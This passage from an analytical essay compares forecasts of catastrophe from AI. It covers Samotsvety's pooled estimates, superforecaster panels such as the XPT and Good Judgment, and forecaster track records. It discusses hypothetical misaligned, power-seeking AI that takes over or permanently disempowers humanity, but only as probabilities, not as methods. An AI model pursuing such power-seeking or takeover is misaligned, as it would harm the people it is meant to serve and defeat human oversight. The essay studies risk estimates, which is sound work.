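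But the panel has also underestimated AI progress on questions that can already be checked. Forecasting Research Institute asked for the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less. Given that record, the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 are probably too late.

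If Lifland is right about 2027 and AGI follows before 2030, the risk is 60% by his 2022 estimate for that period, 10 points above his overall estimate at the time. He may no longer hold that view. His new dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project explained that his team decided in August to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast is similarly conditional. His third route to success, worth 20 of the original 50 points, depends on such a slowdown. If governments or companies hold AI back, AGI should arrive later than he now expects, and that route would still be possible.

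## What chance did members give AI of killing a million people in a year?

In October 2024, members of Samotsvety gave AI about a 10% chance of directly killing more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Seven people took part, aiming to help Sentinel, the risk-monitoring group that Sempere had co-founded. Sempere, Lifland, Mann and Bilge had also made the 2022 forecasts, and were joined by Jack Chen, Vidur Kapur and Chinmay Ingalavi.

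They considered sixteen kinds of calamity, and Samotsvety published a pooled answer or a model's estimate for each. These were the eight most likely:

| Calamity | Chance of over a million deaths in one of the ten years | Lowest and highest answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| A third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
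| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Accidents with drugs, biotechnology or contaminated food and water | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |

The other eight ranged from volcanoes, at 1%, to exotic physics disasters, at less than one in a hundred million.

The forecasters could start from history when estimating the chances for wars and pandemics. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that were deadly enough, which implies a 4% chance a year and about a 34% chance over ten years. Most members gave a lower probability, and the listed reasons include better treatments and the lessons of Covid-19. One war forecast, 21.5%, was based on death rates between 1400 and 2000.

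AI has never killed close to a million people, so members had no record of such deaths to start from, and their answers were much further apart than those for war or pandemics. The highest and lowest answers imply odds that differ by a factor of about 66 for AI, compared with 3 for war and 4 for pandemics.

(Samotsvety also gives 25% for war, based on a list of five answers. Adding an answer of 18%, the bottom of the range in the table, brings the result down to 23%, so the list probably leaves one out.)

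### How six answers became 9.7%

Six of the seven members gave a probability for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The figures are anonymous. Samotsvety pooled them with the geometric mean of odds, as it did in 2022, but this time it kept the highest and lowest.

| Answer | Odds |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0101 |
| 2% | 0.0204 |
| 10% | 0.1111 |
| 16% | 0.1905 |
| 35% | 0.5385 |
| 40% | 0.6667 |

- Multiply the six odds together: 0.000001566
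- Take the sixth root: 0.1078
- Turn the result back into a probability: 0.1078 / 1.1078 = 9.7%

Samotsvety labels this figure a geometric mean of "forecaster probabilities", but that would be 8.7%. The 9.7% comes from the odds.

Other ways of combining the same six answers give higher figures:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds, all six answers | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without the 1% and the 40% | 11% |
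| Median | 13% |
| Ordinary average | 17.3% |

The 11% is calculated with the 2022 method, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts. This lowered the risk figures in 2022, but it raises the result here because the lowest forecast, 1%, is more extreme in odds than the highest, 40%.

Three members gave probabilities above the median of 13% and three gave probabilities below it, but the median doesn't show how far above or below they were. It would still be 13% if the two highest answers had been 90%.

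The ordinary average suits a reader who thinks exactly one member is right but can't tell which. It depends mostly on the two members who gave the highest probabilities, which add up to 75 of the total 104 percentage points.

The published 9.7% is a geometric mean of odds, which is much more sensitive to low answers than an ordinary average. If the member who said 1% had said 0.1%, the published figure would have fallen to 6.8%, while the ordinary average would have stayed at about 17%. Without that member, the published figure would have been about 15%. "About 10%" is a fair report of what Samotsvety calculated, but it depends heavily on one member's answer.

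None of these figures describes the group well. Two members thought the disaster very unlikely, two put its probability at 10% or a little more, and two put it above one in three.

### One member's calculation, and another's mood

One of the members' comments gives the numbers behind a forecast. It starts with the chance of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, and then asks how likely AI is to kill a million people in a year with and without it:

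- Chance of superintelligence within ten years: 40%
- Chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives: 70%
- Chance of a million deaths from AI if it doesn't: 20%

The total is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 40%. This matches the highest of the six answers, so the member who gave that answer probably made the comment.

The 20% is perhaps the most surprising of the three numbers, because someone who ruled out superintelligence in the next ten years but accepted the rest of this reasoning would still give AI a 20% chance of killing a million people in a year, twice the group's figure. The member was thinking of people misusing AI or fighting wars with it, and thought both more likely if AI came fairly close to superintelligence. The 70% also depends on counting AI-powered wars, along with misuse and takeovers.

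Another member commented, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric mean. The geometric mean would be about 2%, and the ordinary average is about 10%. Both figures are among the six answers, so we can't tell which answer this member gave.

The choice of method changes this person's forecast by a factor of five. If each mood is equally likely to be right, the forecast should be 10%.

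A third comment compares the question with forecasts on Metaculus. According to the comment, forecasters there gave a 5% chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity by 2100, and expected half of such catastrophes to happen by 2035. That suggests about a 2.5% chance of some 800 million deaths within roughly the same ten years. The two lowest Samotsvety answers, 1% and 2%, are lower than that, even though they are for a far smaller disaster. Either those two members disagreed strongly with the Metaculus forecasts or they hadn't worked through what the forecasts implied.

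### When AI causes a war

Samotsvety counted a disaster in every category it fit. If an AI invented a biological weapon and somebody used it in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

This means that adding the 10% for AI to the 23% for war could overstate the chance of at least one of the two. That chance would be 23% if every AI disaster were also a war, and 33% if they never overlapped.

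The AI and war forecasts probably overlap a lot for at least one member, who calculated the risk of war from a 40% chance of superintelligence. This member put the chance of a sufficiently deadly war at about 60% if superintelligence arrives, because it would destabilise the world, and about 25% if it doesn't. Together, these give 39%, close to the highest war forecast of 40%. This member probably also gave the 40% forecast for AI, and some of the deaths in the two forecasts would come from the same wars.

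Some members may not have understood the rule when they answered. One commenter was "not sure whether AI-caused wars count" under AI. Some of the gap between 1% and 40% may therefore come from members answering slightly different questions, as well as any disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Samotsvety could have avoided this by asking separately about deaths in wars and deaths by other means.

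### Why 10% is not a fall from 25%

The 2022 and 2024 forecasts answer different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that Samotsvety had become less worried. The 25% in 2022 was for misaligned takeover by 2100. Some of the differences between the two questions make the 2024 probability higher, while others make it lower.

The most obvious difference is the deadline. The 2024 question covers ten years and the 2022 question covered about 78. If the risk of takeover were spread evenly over that time, a 25% chance by 2100 would mean only about 3.6% in any ten years. (It wouldn't really be spread evenly, since takeover requires AI that nobody had yet built.)

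The 2024 question counts deaths, whether or not humanity loses control of its future. A million people is about 0.012% of the world's population. An AI-assisted attack could kill that many and leave governments everywhere in charge, which would count under the 2024 question but not the 2022 one. A peaceful takeover, even a permanent one, would count only under the 2022 question unless it killed enough people in a single year.

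A forecaster could therefore have given takeover a 25% chance when asked in 2022 and mass deaths a 10% chance when asked in 2024 without changing their mind. Most of the 2022 forecasters also didn't take part in 2024.

A million deaths in a year is still a high threshold. One member estimated that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people in two years, a tenth of that rate. But the threshold is far lower than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), where experts give a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

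### Sentinel and its own forecasts

Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel funding memo* (2024) explains why they founded Sentinel. Much work on existential risk relies on models of the world that people can't test for years, so mistakes may go unnoticed. Good forecasters do best when predicting months ahead. Sempere and Sur therefore wanted forecasters to follow the news every week and alert an emergency response team when a risk became high enough.

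The memo's main AI example is persuasion. If the forecasters saw signs of someone testing AI propaganda on a small scale, the response team could try to trace who was behind it and build tools to detect it. Sentinel now describes that team as "somewhat inactive", but the forecasters still publish their weekly brief.

The October 2024 exercise covered the next ten years, much longer than the periods for which the memo claims special skill. Sempere concluded from the exercise that war was more likely than he had realized and that people in his circles neglected the risk.

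Sentinel's estimates are evidence of what some Samotsvety members and their colleagues think, but they are not new Samotsvety forecasts. All four of Sentinel's forecasters in August 2024 belonged to Samotsvety. Its current foresight team has five people, and only Sempere, Kapur and Bilge were among the seven who made the October 2024 forecasts. Lifland and Mann are not on Sentinel's team.

Most of the weekly AI questions are about events much nearer in time than an AI takeover. In late 2025, for example, Sentinel gave a 34% chance that Nvidia would have permission to sell its advanced Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026. Individual answers ranged from 20% to 50%.

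The forecasters estimated the risk of major cyberattacks in April 2026, after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Sempere (2026) reports a 14% chance that an attack or campaign of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 25%. The attack didn't have to involve AI, and the forecasters noted that three email worms in the early 2000s had caused that much damage without it. They put the chance of at least $78 billion in damage at about 5%.

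That last figure helps explain why some surveys report much higher risks from AI. *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), a study of 272 experts, put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the same threshold of a million deaths, but also counted losses of over $100 billion and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A 5% yearly chance of a $78 billion cyberattack would add up to about 23% over five years. A survey that counts financial losses can therefore produce high numbers even if the experts think mass deaths are unlikely.

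Sentinel's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is its most relevant to the 2024 figure. By April 2026, five of its forecasters had given their median years for an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task: 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The middle one is 2031, which Sentinel first misprinted as 2039 and then corrected. In the pooled forecast, the chance that superintelligence arrives by October 2027 was 10%.

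Three of the five therefore gave superintelligence at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, three years before the end of the period in the 2024 question. The member who published a calculation in 2024 had given superintelligence a 40% chance by 2034. Raising that to 60% and keeping the member's other two numbers would increase the chance of a million deaths from 40% to 50%. But Sentinel's dates assume that neither governments nor AI companies slow development and that no catastrophe disrupts it, so the chance of superintelligence by 2034 without those assumptions should be lower than the dates suggest.

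## How far are the forecasts from superforecaster medians?

Samotsvety's 2022 risk estimates are about 4 to 66 times as high as the medians from two panels of superforecasters, depending on which questions one compares. The gap is smallest where the questions are most alike. Different definitions and different forecasts of when AGI will arrive explain some of the remaining gap, but the forecasters still disagree, mostly about whether misaligned AI systems that cause serious damage would go on to take over.

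| Samotsvety, 2022 | Superforecaster median | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25%: misaligned takeover by 2100 | 2.13%: AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 (XPT) | 12 | 15 |
| 25%: misaligned takeover by 2100 | 0.38%: human extinction from AI by 2100 (XPT) | 66 | 87 |
| 38%: existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 3%: human extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 (XPT) | 13 | 20 |
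| 38%: the same | 6%: existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200, given AGI by 2070 (Good Judgment) | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 23%: the same, the five forecasters outside EA | 6%: the same (Good Judgment) | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Odds are better than probabilities for comparing forecasts when one of the probabilities is large. No forecast can be three times as high as 38%, for example, because probabilities stop at 100%. The ratio of the odds also shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move a forecaster from one probability to the other. To move from 6% to 38%, a forecaster would need evidence about ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

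Four of the eleven Samotsvety forecasters were superforecasters themselves, so these gaps are not between superforecasters and everyone else.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, overlapping with Samotsvety's survey. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on various risks. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both while working in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

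Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Participants were scored on how well they predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
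| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Samotsvety's 25% for takeover is about twice the AI experts' 12% for catastrophe. The five forecasters outside EA gave takeover 14%, which is close to the experts' figure and more than six times the superforecasters'. The questions differ, so this doesn't show that the five agreed with the experts. But it does show that a group can be far above the superforecaster median without being full of committed effective altruists. (The XPT's experts did have more links to EA than its superforecasters. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the finding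 that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had been to an EA meetup.)

Individual answers also varied enormously around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the combined answers from superforecasters and domain experts on extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Some participants therefore gave extinction a higher probability than Samotsvety as a group gave takeover.

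The ratio of 66 is the least reliable in the table because its denominator, 0.38%, is so small. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. Even a much weaker effect could change the 0.38% a lot, but it would matter less for an answer like 25%.

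Superforecasters and experts in the XPT agreed more about which risks to prioritise than about how likely those risks were. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and again when asked to divide the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear weapons than to AI only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

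### The closest match

Good Judgment's panel answered a question much closer to Samotsvety's. Open Philanthropy paid the company to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 of them each worked through it alone. Others then joined them on a platform where they could challenge each other, and everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

The panel also estimated the chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200. The median was 6%. Samotsvety's 38% also assumes AGI by 2070 and includes catastrophes with survivors.

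The two questions still differ in deadline and scope. The panel's has a deadline of 2200 and Samotsvety's has none, which probably matters little to people who expect the danger soon after AGI. Samotsvety's also covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including deliberate misuse. For takeover alone, given TAI, Samotsvety's implied probabilities are about 31% for the whole group and 16% for the five members outside EA. These are about five times and just under three times the panel's 6%. In odds, the ratios are about seven and three.

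So for the five, the gap on the most similar question is no larger than the gap between forecasts of 10% and 25%, but the whole group's gap is harder to dismiss.

The XPT's organisers asked a similar question in a survey after the tournament, and 78 superforecasters answered it. The survey used almost the same definition of AGI as the FTX questions but covered only extinction:

| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
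| --- | --- | --- |
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' probability of extinction triples when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200, while the experts' probability hardly changes. Superforecasters therefore place about two thirds of the extinction risk before 2200 in the years after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI arrives. Someone who expects events to move that slowly will give a low probability to any disaster by 2100, even if they take the long-run danger seriously.

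### How much do definitions and dates explain?

AI systems could permanently take power and leave most people alive, which would count toward Samotsvety's forecast but not toward either of the XPT's main questions. This explains part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if mass death were surprisingly rare in takeovers. If the true chance of takeover by 2100 were 25% and the true chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity were 2.13%, at most about one takeover in twelve could kill that many people. For extinction, the limit would be about one in 66.

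Lifland has said he thinks an AI in control is less than 50% likely to kill everyone. If half of takeovers ended in extinction, Samotsvety's 25% would imply a 12.5% chance of extinction, still about 33 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%.

**Other catastrophes.** Unlike the XPT's figures, Samotsvety's 25% is conditional on no other disaster stopping AI development first. XPT superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9%. Even if all of that risk came from disasters that prevented advanced AI, excluding them would raise the superforecasters' 2.13% only to about 2.3%.

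**AGI dates** matter much more. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, whereas Samotsvety had given 32% by late 2042. Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples the XPT superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2100, but assuming TAI raises Samotsvety's probability of takeover only from 25% to 31%. Different expectations about dates therefore account for a factor of about three and a half in the gap between the forecasts.

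When both groups assume advanced AI, Samotsvety's 31% probability of takeover is still 31 times the XPT superforecasters' 1% probability of extinction by 2100. If only half of takeovers led to extinction, the ratio would be about 15. That is a rough estimate of the two groups' real disagreement, and it is larger than Samotsvety's gap with Good Judgment's panel.

Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters expected AGI sooner than the XPT's superforecasters did. The panel's median probabilities of AGI were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Its 2070 figure was three times the XPT group's. Some of the difference may be due to ChatGPT, which came out after the tournament ended and before the panel's last update.

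In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned experts gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The gap was much smaller for a broader set of serious harms over the next thousand years, to which the concerned experts gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected the harm to come later or to be less complete.

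### Which steps divide them?

Good Judgment's panel also gave probabilities for each of Carlsmith's six steps, so we can see where it disagrees with Lifland, the only Samotsvety member who has published estimates for each step. The panel's deadline was 2070, while Lifland has given estimates for both 2070 and 2100.

| Step | Panel, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
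| APS systems are possible and affordable | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| *First three steps multiplied* | *42%* | *44%* | *51%* |
| Unintended power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 5% | 80% | 80% |
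| That is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| *Last three steps multiplied* | *0.5%* | *68%* | *68%* |

With the same deadline, Lifland and the panel almost agree on the first three steps. Both give a little over 40% probability that companies can build APS systems, want to use them, and find safe ones much harder to build. Carlsmith's original numbers for these steps multiply to only 21%.

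Nearly all of their disagreement is about the last three steps, where Lifland's combined probability is about 137 times the panel's. The largest gap is on disempowerment, which Lifland puts at 80% and the panel at 5%, a factor of 16. If Lifland kept his other numbers and used the panel's 5% for that step, his estimate for 2070 would drop from 30% to about 2%. Using only the panel's figure for damage would lower it to 8%, and using only its figure for the last step would lower it to 13%.

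The panel's 5% means that its median member gave people a 95% chance of keeping or regaining control even after misaligned AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. Lifland thinks few systems could do that much damage without also being able to take over.

XPT teams had similar disagreements in their written explanations. Forecasters who saw little danger expected people to defend themselves, regulation to work, and the obvious risk to stop anyone from giving AI control over critical systems. Others replied that people would hand over those systems because AI would run them much more efficiently, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once. Some of the sceptical arguments apply only to extinction. For example, an AI would gain little by hunting down the several million people who live in remote places. That is a reason to expect survivors, but they could still have lost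 control of the world for good.

At the last step, the panel thought it more likely than not that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would fall short of an existential catastrophe. The disagreement here may be partly about facts, such as how AI systems would treat people. Unlike the earlier disagreements, it is also about values, since two people could expect the same future and disagree about whether it had lost most of its worth. This step doesn't affect Samotsvety's 25%, which is for takeover alone.

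The panel's medians for each step are a better guide to where it disagrees with Lifland than to how much. They multiply to 0.2%, but the panel's median for the whole chain was 1%. For the 21 superforecasters who worked alone in 2022, the product was higher than the median for the whole chain, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. The median at each step can come from a different person, so the product may not match anyone's view.

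A reviewer's overall estimate could also differ from the product of their own numbers. One superforecaster with AI expertise gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but put the overall risk at 15%. Five of the 21 reviewers put it at 5% or more, and another answered "20% or around 0%".

Between the first and last rounds, the median forecast fell from 13.5% to 5% for disempowerment and from 76.5% to 40% for the final step, but rose from 0.3% to 1% for the whole chain. New people had joined by the last round, so these shifts don't show how much discussion changed anyone's mind.

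### What a newer panel expects

The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for forecasts under scenarios with different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

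The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the AI experts' medians for this question but not the superforecasters'. The figures with no assumption about speed come from the institute's later post on automated forecasts.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Samotsvety's 25% compared with the 2100 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
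| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 12.5 times |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 5 times |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 2.5 times |

Calculated using odds, the figures in the last column would be about 16, 6 and 3. As with the XPT, takeovers that kill too few people don't count, so part of each gap comes from the definition.

The experts' 5% is lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, despite the progress in AI between the two forecasts. The difference is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two projects recruited different people and only about 30 AI experts answered the XPT's question.

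The rapid scenario is becoming the more useful comparison. Todd found that superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more than experts have, and a forecaster who expects slow progress will give too little weight to the dangers of fast progress. Panel members with high estimates and those with low estimates agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would make governments intervene before one killed a tenth of humanity.

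Superforecasters gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050. The experts' figure was 62%. In the XPT, superforecasters had put the risk of catastrophe at less than a fifth of the AI experts' figure. They are now slightly more worried than the experts about smaller harms, which is consistent with the results from Good Judgment's panel, where the sharpest disagreement with Lifland was over whether damage would grow into disempowerment.

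The institute has also begun asking AI models for forecasts, after one matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. In September, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The 2100 median is nearly six times what the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022, and about half of Samotsvety's 25% for takeover.

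## How much weight do the forecasts deserve?

Samotsvety's record is a good reason to take its forecasts of AI progress seriously, but a much weaker reason to prefer its probabilities of AI takeover to lower ones. Its members earned their reputation mostly on questions that would be resolved within a year, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeover. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which favours those who predicted rapid progress but is little evidence of who is right about the danger.

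### What the team won

Forecasting sites usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for that question is (*p* − *o*)². Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 30% scores 0.49. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. (Good Judgment Open adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.)

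Raw scores depend on how hard the questions are, so Foretell and its successor INFER used a relative Brier score, which subtracts the crowd's score from the forecaster's. A negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the totals for the two seasons the team won:

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 |
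| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 |

Samotsvety quotes Scott Alexander's description of the win as "around twice as good as the next-best team". Its own totals show a bigger lead, nearly 15 times in 2020 and nearly four times in 2021. These ratios compare how far each team beat the crowd, not how large its errors were. Suppose the crowd has a Brier score of 0.30, one team 0.25 and another 0.20. Relative to the crowd, the teams score −0.05 and −0.10, so the better team looks twice as good, although its Brier score is only a fifth lower.

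Individual records on Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret. Eight of the eleven people who made the 2022 AI forecasts list a Brier score there, and all eight beat the median by 21% to 37%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* suggests taking the square root of a Brier score to convert it to an error in probability. By that method, Yagudin's typical error was about 30 percentage points, compared with 37 for the median forecaster, assuming yes-or-no questions.

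Some of the advantage may come from choosing the right questions. Lifland says in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that his lead on Good Judgment Open is a bit inflated because he sometimes picked questions on which the crowd looked very wrong, after tips from other forecasters. Rankings have a similar problem. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* notes that sites often mix accuracy with measures of activity. Lifland ranked ninth on Metaculus in 2022 after trying to answer almost every question for about a year.

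Three members have no Good Judgment Open score. Hickman and Stafforini did very well elsewhere, but Lyzhov, the member who is most clearly an AI specialist, lists no forecasting results.

### A record on short questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, lists 20 of Lifland's scores from early 2022. He beat the crowd on 14 of them. Nearly all the scores cover periods of a year or less, and many cover six months. Seven of the questions mention AI or machine learning, but they are about things like the number of AI papers or the share of press releases that mention AI ethics, and none are about what an AI system will be able to do.

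Lifland's results were ordinary when he did forecast AI abilities. He came 70th out of 146 in a 2022 contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. He had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. He thought he had not foreseen how many easy improvements people would find after GPT-3 drew attention to language models. He then moved his median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

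The top forecaster on INFER's all-time ranking was about average at forecasting AI progress, which he underestimated. The surprise made him somewhat more worried, and in July 2022 he guessed that his probability of AI doom by 2100 would end up between 20% and 60%. But he said he was confused about how to turn a benchmark result into a forecast like that.

80,000 Hours warns that skill at forecasting current events may not carry over to radically new events decades away. This warning applies equally to superforecasters and Samotsvety, so it is a reason to trust both groups' forecasts of AI takeover less, without favouring either group.

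### Where Lifland ranked his own team

In Samotsvety's 2022 post, Lifland said how much weight he gives to different forecasts of AI risk when he relies on other people's views. From most to least:

1. Individuals with great judgement who have spent a huge amount of time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts
3. Pooled forecasts from superforecasters
4. Individual AI experts with great judgement who haven't spent much time forecasting the risk
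5. Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI experts

Lifland was least sure about the fourth group, which he could imagine moving up to second. His ranking doesn't necessarily support a high estimate. Carlsmith, whom he placed above his own team, had first put the risk by 2070 at 5% and by then had raised it to more than 10%.

One reader asked why Metaculus's estimate of the risk was only 2% to 2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's. Lifland replied that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had put in as much work as reading Carlsmith's report would take. The site also pools forecasts from anyone who opens an account. Another commenter on the Samotsvety post said that Lifland alone was about as accurate as the whole Metaculus crowd, so a team of similar people should easily beat it.

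That is a good argument about ordinary questions, but Metaculus has done well on AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest in 2021 on how quickly models would improve at tests including MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The true result was far outside what they expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt himself and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. (The two reviews disagree on this last point, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* has experts doing worse than the forecasters.)

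Lifland distrusted surveys of AI experts because most experts don't see forecasting very powerful AI as their job, and because their answers change greatly with the wording. In a 2023 survey, for example, the researchers' median answers were a 50% chance of AI doing every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance of AI automating every occupation by 2079, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

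The XPT's superforecasters were inconsistent too. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that they gave a 3.8% chance that yearly world economic growth would exceed 15% by 2070. They gave only a 3% chance of the same event by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one.

### Did he pick superforecasters' worst mistakes?

Lifland admitted that he was biased in ranking his team above superforecasters, but said he was pretty confident from personal experience. A reader asked whether he meant particular topics or forecasting in general, and Lifland answered that he meant it generally, though probably especially on AI. In support, he pointed out that he, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places on INFER and had done much better there than at least a few superforecasters. He also gave two examples of mistakes he had noticed in advance:

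- **Ukraine.** A few weeks before Russia's invasion, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that it wouldn't happen. Lifland gave 55%.
- **Covid.** During the Delta wave, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that average daily cases would rise above 140,000, and 2% that they would rise above 210,000. The peak was about 150,000.

The reader had followed Covid closely and remembered the second question as extremely easy, so he suspected that the example was unrepresentative, because anyone looking for mistakes by even an elite group can find some. He wanted a comparison on questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed that this would be better and said he would like to see a tournament between Samotsvety and superforecasters. But most superforecaster predictions are private. Lifland had looked at the public ones on perhaps 25 to 50 days in total, with only about five displayed at a time, so he hadn't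 had many to choose from.

Lifland also thought the superforecasters' mistake looked worse because the question was easy, and the reader accepted this. A superforecaster then added that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, since nobody rewards them for studying every question in depth. He thought Samotsvety was probably close to an ideal group, though it was less diverse and used simpler methods for pooling forecasts.

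The two examples are weak evidence. Lifland also thought an invasion of Ukraine less likely than not. His 45% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.71 for the superforecasters' 16%, but a gap like that on one question could easily be luck. The INFER results are better evidence because they cover many questions, but they compare Samotsvety's founders with a few individual superforecasters, whereas Lifland's ranking is about pooled forecasts.

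### Eleven people and one reading group

Lifland recruited people partly for their "sensible comments", which must have meant comments that existing members found sensible. This is a reasonable way to find good colleagues, but it tends to select people who reason alike. The members then discussed the same report, so they may have made the same mistakes.

A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes matter. If *n* people's errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

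*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, eleven forecasters provide only as much information as 2.75 independent ones. The 88 superforecasters who answered the XPT's main AI questions would provide only as much as about 3.2. The larger sample is therefore a big advantage only if its members' errors are much less correlated than Samotsvety's.

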